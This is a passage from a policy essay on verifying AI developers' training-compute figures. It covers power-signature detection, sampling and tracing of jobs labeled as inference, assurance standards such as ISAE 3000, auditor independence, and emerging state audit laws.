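Power meters could test some of the labels. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the repeating rhythm in the power use of chips training a model together. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs under a declared inference workload, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This could show that a cluster recorded as serving customers was training a model. The method isn't designed to distinguish inference that produces answers for customers from inference that produces training data.

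Another option is to make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes small groups of chips whose outside connections are too slow for the groups to train a model together. An auditor could be fairly confident that such chips hadn't taken part in a large training run, but would still need to know where their output went.

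### Following the output

An auditor could sample jobs labeled as inference and check whether the output of each went to a customer, an employee, a test or a training dataset. A customer's account record would support the label, while finding the output in training data would contradict it.

The sample can be small even if the developer runs billions of jobs. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking whether an AI service runs its models honestly, uses this formula for the number of checks:

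N = log(η) ÷ log(1 − α × d)

Here α is the share of bad cases, d is the chance that a check recognizes one, and η is the acceptable chance of missing them all. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of cases. If 10% of responses are dishonest and a check recognizes 1% of those, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Tracing a job to its output should work much more often than 1% of the time. In the relabeled ledger, 1.5 of the 21.5 units of compute recorded as inference are really training, or about 7%. If the auditor selects jobs in proportion to their compute and recognizes half of the mislabeled ones, 85 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

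Estimating how much compute the developer mislabeled takes a larger sample than detecting that some was mislabeled. Suppose the checks are perfectly reliable and the auditor finds 6 mislabeled jobs among the 85. The 95% confidence interval for the mislabeled share is about 3% to 15% of recorded inference, which puts the correct training figure between 9.6 and 12.2. The auditor would have shown that the ledger was wrong but not whether the model crossed the threshold of 10.

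An auditor can also work backward from the training data. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers show where a random sample of their data came from, which for synthetic data could mean producing the program that generated it. The auditor could then find the corresponding job in the ledger and check its label. This is more direct than searching through a huge amount of genuine customer inference for missing training compute. But it requires a complete dataset and good records of where the data came from, and Baker and colleagues warn that those origins may be hard to verify.

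Other methods can check whether the developer ran the inference as claimed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted version using the same random seed, allowing for small numerical differences. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs of sampled parts of the calculation, but acknowledges that even proving every part would not establish how much physical computation took place. Neither method is designed to show what the developer did with the output, so an auditor would still need the records.

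### Policies, random checks and signatures

DXC's employees had no adequate policy for deciding which costs belonged in a special category. A compute policy could define each category, explain how to divide shared work, and require a developer to disclose any changes and recalculate the compute figures for earlier models.

Suppose last year's model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including 1 × 10^24 for synthetic data. This year the developer stops counting synthetic data and reports 9 × 10^24 for its new model. If it also has to restate last year's figure as 7 × 10^24, readers will ask why that figure fell. Recalculating it should be fairly simple if the developer has kept its job records. But if the developer never counted synthetic data, both years' figures would be wrong in the same way, and restatement wouldn't reveal the omission.

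Random enquiries in the UK worked by examining claims that would not normally have attracted attention. There may be so few AI developers that it makes more sense to check all of them every year, including those below the threshold, and use random selection only to choose which of each developer's computing jobs to examine.

An officer's certification is cheap, but the evidence that it prevents misclassification is weak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts, and Abernathy and colleagues found no significant difference in classification shifting before and after the act. The act also made many other changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certification.

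An officer's signature would mean more if it covered a specific fact, such as whether any output from work recorded as inference went into training. The officer would then have to ask the people who did the work. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees review the parts of a declaration about their own work and report discrepancies confidentially. They note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, though their reports wouldn't help if everyone who knew about a false label stayed loyal to the company.

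### Few developers, mixed purposes and trade secrets

Perhaps 20 developers would be near a threshold, far too few for a regression like McVay's. Checking a random few wouldn't give a reliable error rate either. If 9 of the 20 had mislabeled compute and a regulator checked 4 at random, there would be a 7% chance that it picked none of the 9.

The small number of AI developers is a good objection to comparing them with one another, but most of the useful checks don't require such comparisons. The expected-inference calculation uses a developer's own models and token counts, and tracing uses the developer's own computing jobs. Having so few developers also makes it feasible to examine every one.

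Inference that serves two purposes, such as answering customers and producing training data, is harder to classify. Counting all of it as training might put a developer over the threshold mainly because it has many customers, while counting none of it would leave out compute that improved the model.

A separate line for mixed-purpose work would at least show how much compute is in dispute. The developer could report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of undisputed training compute and another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP that also served customers. A regulator would then know that the model's status depends on how the law treats the second amount. The regulator would still have to decide whether to count it, but the developer could no longer settle that silently by choosing a label.

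Trade secrets are a serious concern because the expected-inference calculation needs a model's size and usage, which developers may not want to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests solutions from other industries. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and different auditors could examine different parts of the business. Companies preparing a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

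Software could also run a test without showing the auditor the underlying data. Brundage and colleagues describe one such tool, which OpenMined, a privacy software organization, has tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Sharing one auditor among several AI developers may raise concerns about information leaking between them.

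Customers also have confidential information to protect. To check that a job served a customer, an auditor might need only the account, the time and the number of tokens, not the conversation. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense. Some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data retained, and a compute audit would have to respect that choice.

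### Could a general assurance standard cover a compute statement?

Practitioners already provide assurance on figures unrelated to profit. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a general standard for this work. The IAASB is separate from the IASB, which writes accounting standards.

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to give a positive opinion, for instance that a compute statement complies with the EU's rules. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything suggested a material error. Both levels treat omissions as errors.

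A practitioner may accept the work only if the criteria for judging the figure are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The European guidelines are fairly complete because they list what to count. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results, and the guidelines are weaker on this because developers may choose any method they believe is accurate to within 30%.

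The laws in California and New York are less suitable because they don't settle whether synthetic data counts, so two practitioners could approve different figures for the same model. Under ISAE 3000, criteria set by law are presumed suitable unless there are signs to the contrary, and this disagreement could be one.

The rules for measuring compute are also unsettled. Erben and colleagues say that more work is needed on reinforcement learning for reasoning, systems of several interacting models, and the transfer of abilities from one model to another. They recommend combining the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. If the estimates were 12 × 10^24 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the harmonic mean would be 9.95 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, while the ordinary average of 10.25 × 10^24 would be just over it.

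Someone has to choose a method, but an audit should be possible without perfect agreement on it. Companies calculated operating profit in at least nine ways before IFRS 18, and auditors still signed their accounts. Greenhouse gas emissions are another precedent, because companies often calculate them from activities such as fuel use instead of measuring them directly. The IAASB has had a separate assurance standard for them, ISAE 3410.

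ISAE 3000 also lets a practitioner give assurance on only one part of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that part. A practitioner could therefore give an opinion on total chip-hours before giving one on training compute. The report would need to make clear that the opinion covers only the total, since readers might otherwise take it as evidence that the compute was labeled correctly too.

A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers sustainability information for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It replaces ISAE 3000 for that work, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). The accountancy body ICAEW explains that the greenhouse gas standard is also being phased out, except where a law requires a national version.

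ISAE 3000 is a better fit than ISSA 5000 because a count of training operations isn't normally sustainability information. ISSA 5000 could still help indirectly by covering a developer's energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from energy consumption as a cross-check, partly with data from environmental reporting. Energy figures for whole data centers would help confirm the total amount of compute but not what it was used for.

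### Who would do the checking?

There is no established profession of compute auditors. ISSA 5000 is open to practitioners from any profession, according to ECIIA's *IAASB publishes its global standard on sustainability assurance*. ISAE 3000 also allows practitioners who aren't accountants if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. The person in charge must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the opinion, and can use outside experts after checking their competence and objectivity. An accounting firm could therefore lead a compute audit with help from AI engineers.

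Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into AI auditing, or startups could do it.

Independent auditors may be harder to find than capable ones. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a client and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can threaten its independence. Specialist firms might struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

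Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is probably less of a problem for auditing compute than for auditing safety. A new model may have dangerous abilities that existing tests miss, but an auditor can still count its tokens and trace its training data much as before.

### Proposals to audit AI developers

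Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers that also covers compute figures. They describe four levels of assurance, each giving auditors more access to the company than the last. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Main evidence about compute | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Limited | The developer's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
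| 2: Moderate | Compute allocation records and samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic records of origin | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They warn that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. A level 2 auditor would have some of the records needed to find careless labeling, but would assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving anyone.

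Level 3 is the first at which they expect auditors to be able to confirm that a developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed threshold. In January 2026, they thought it might be ready by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Auditors who confirmed that there were no hidden runs would still have to trace outputs to check whether the developer counted its synthetic data correctly.

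They also propose random sampling of logs, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and a body that supervises the auditors. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

Some of the legal basis for such audits is beginning to appear. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, but in September 2026 the governor signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which is now law, and describes auditors' access to non-public information as becoming a legal obligation. OpenAI has endorsed a plan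 to require independent reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

These measures are mainly meant to check safety. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency laws, compares the new auditors to accounting firms and expects them to verify both safety protocols and legal compliance. Where a developer's legal duties depend on training compute, checking compliance should include checking how the developer counted it. A regulator could make this explicit by requiring the auditor to trace a sample of the work the developer left out of its training figure.
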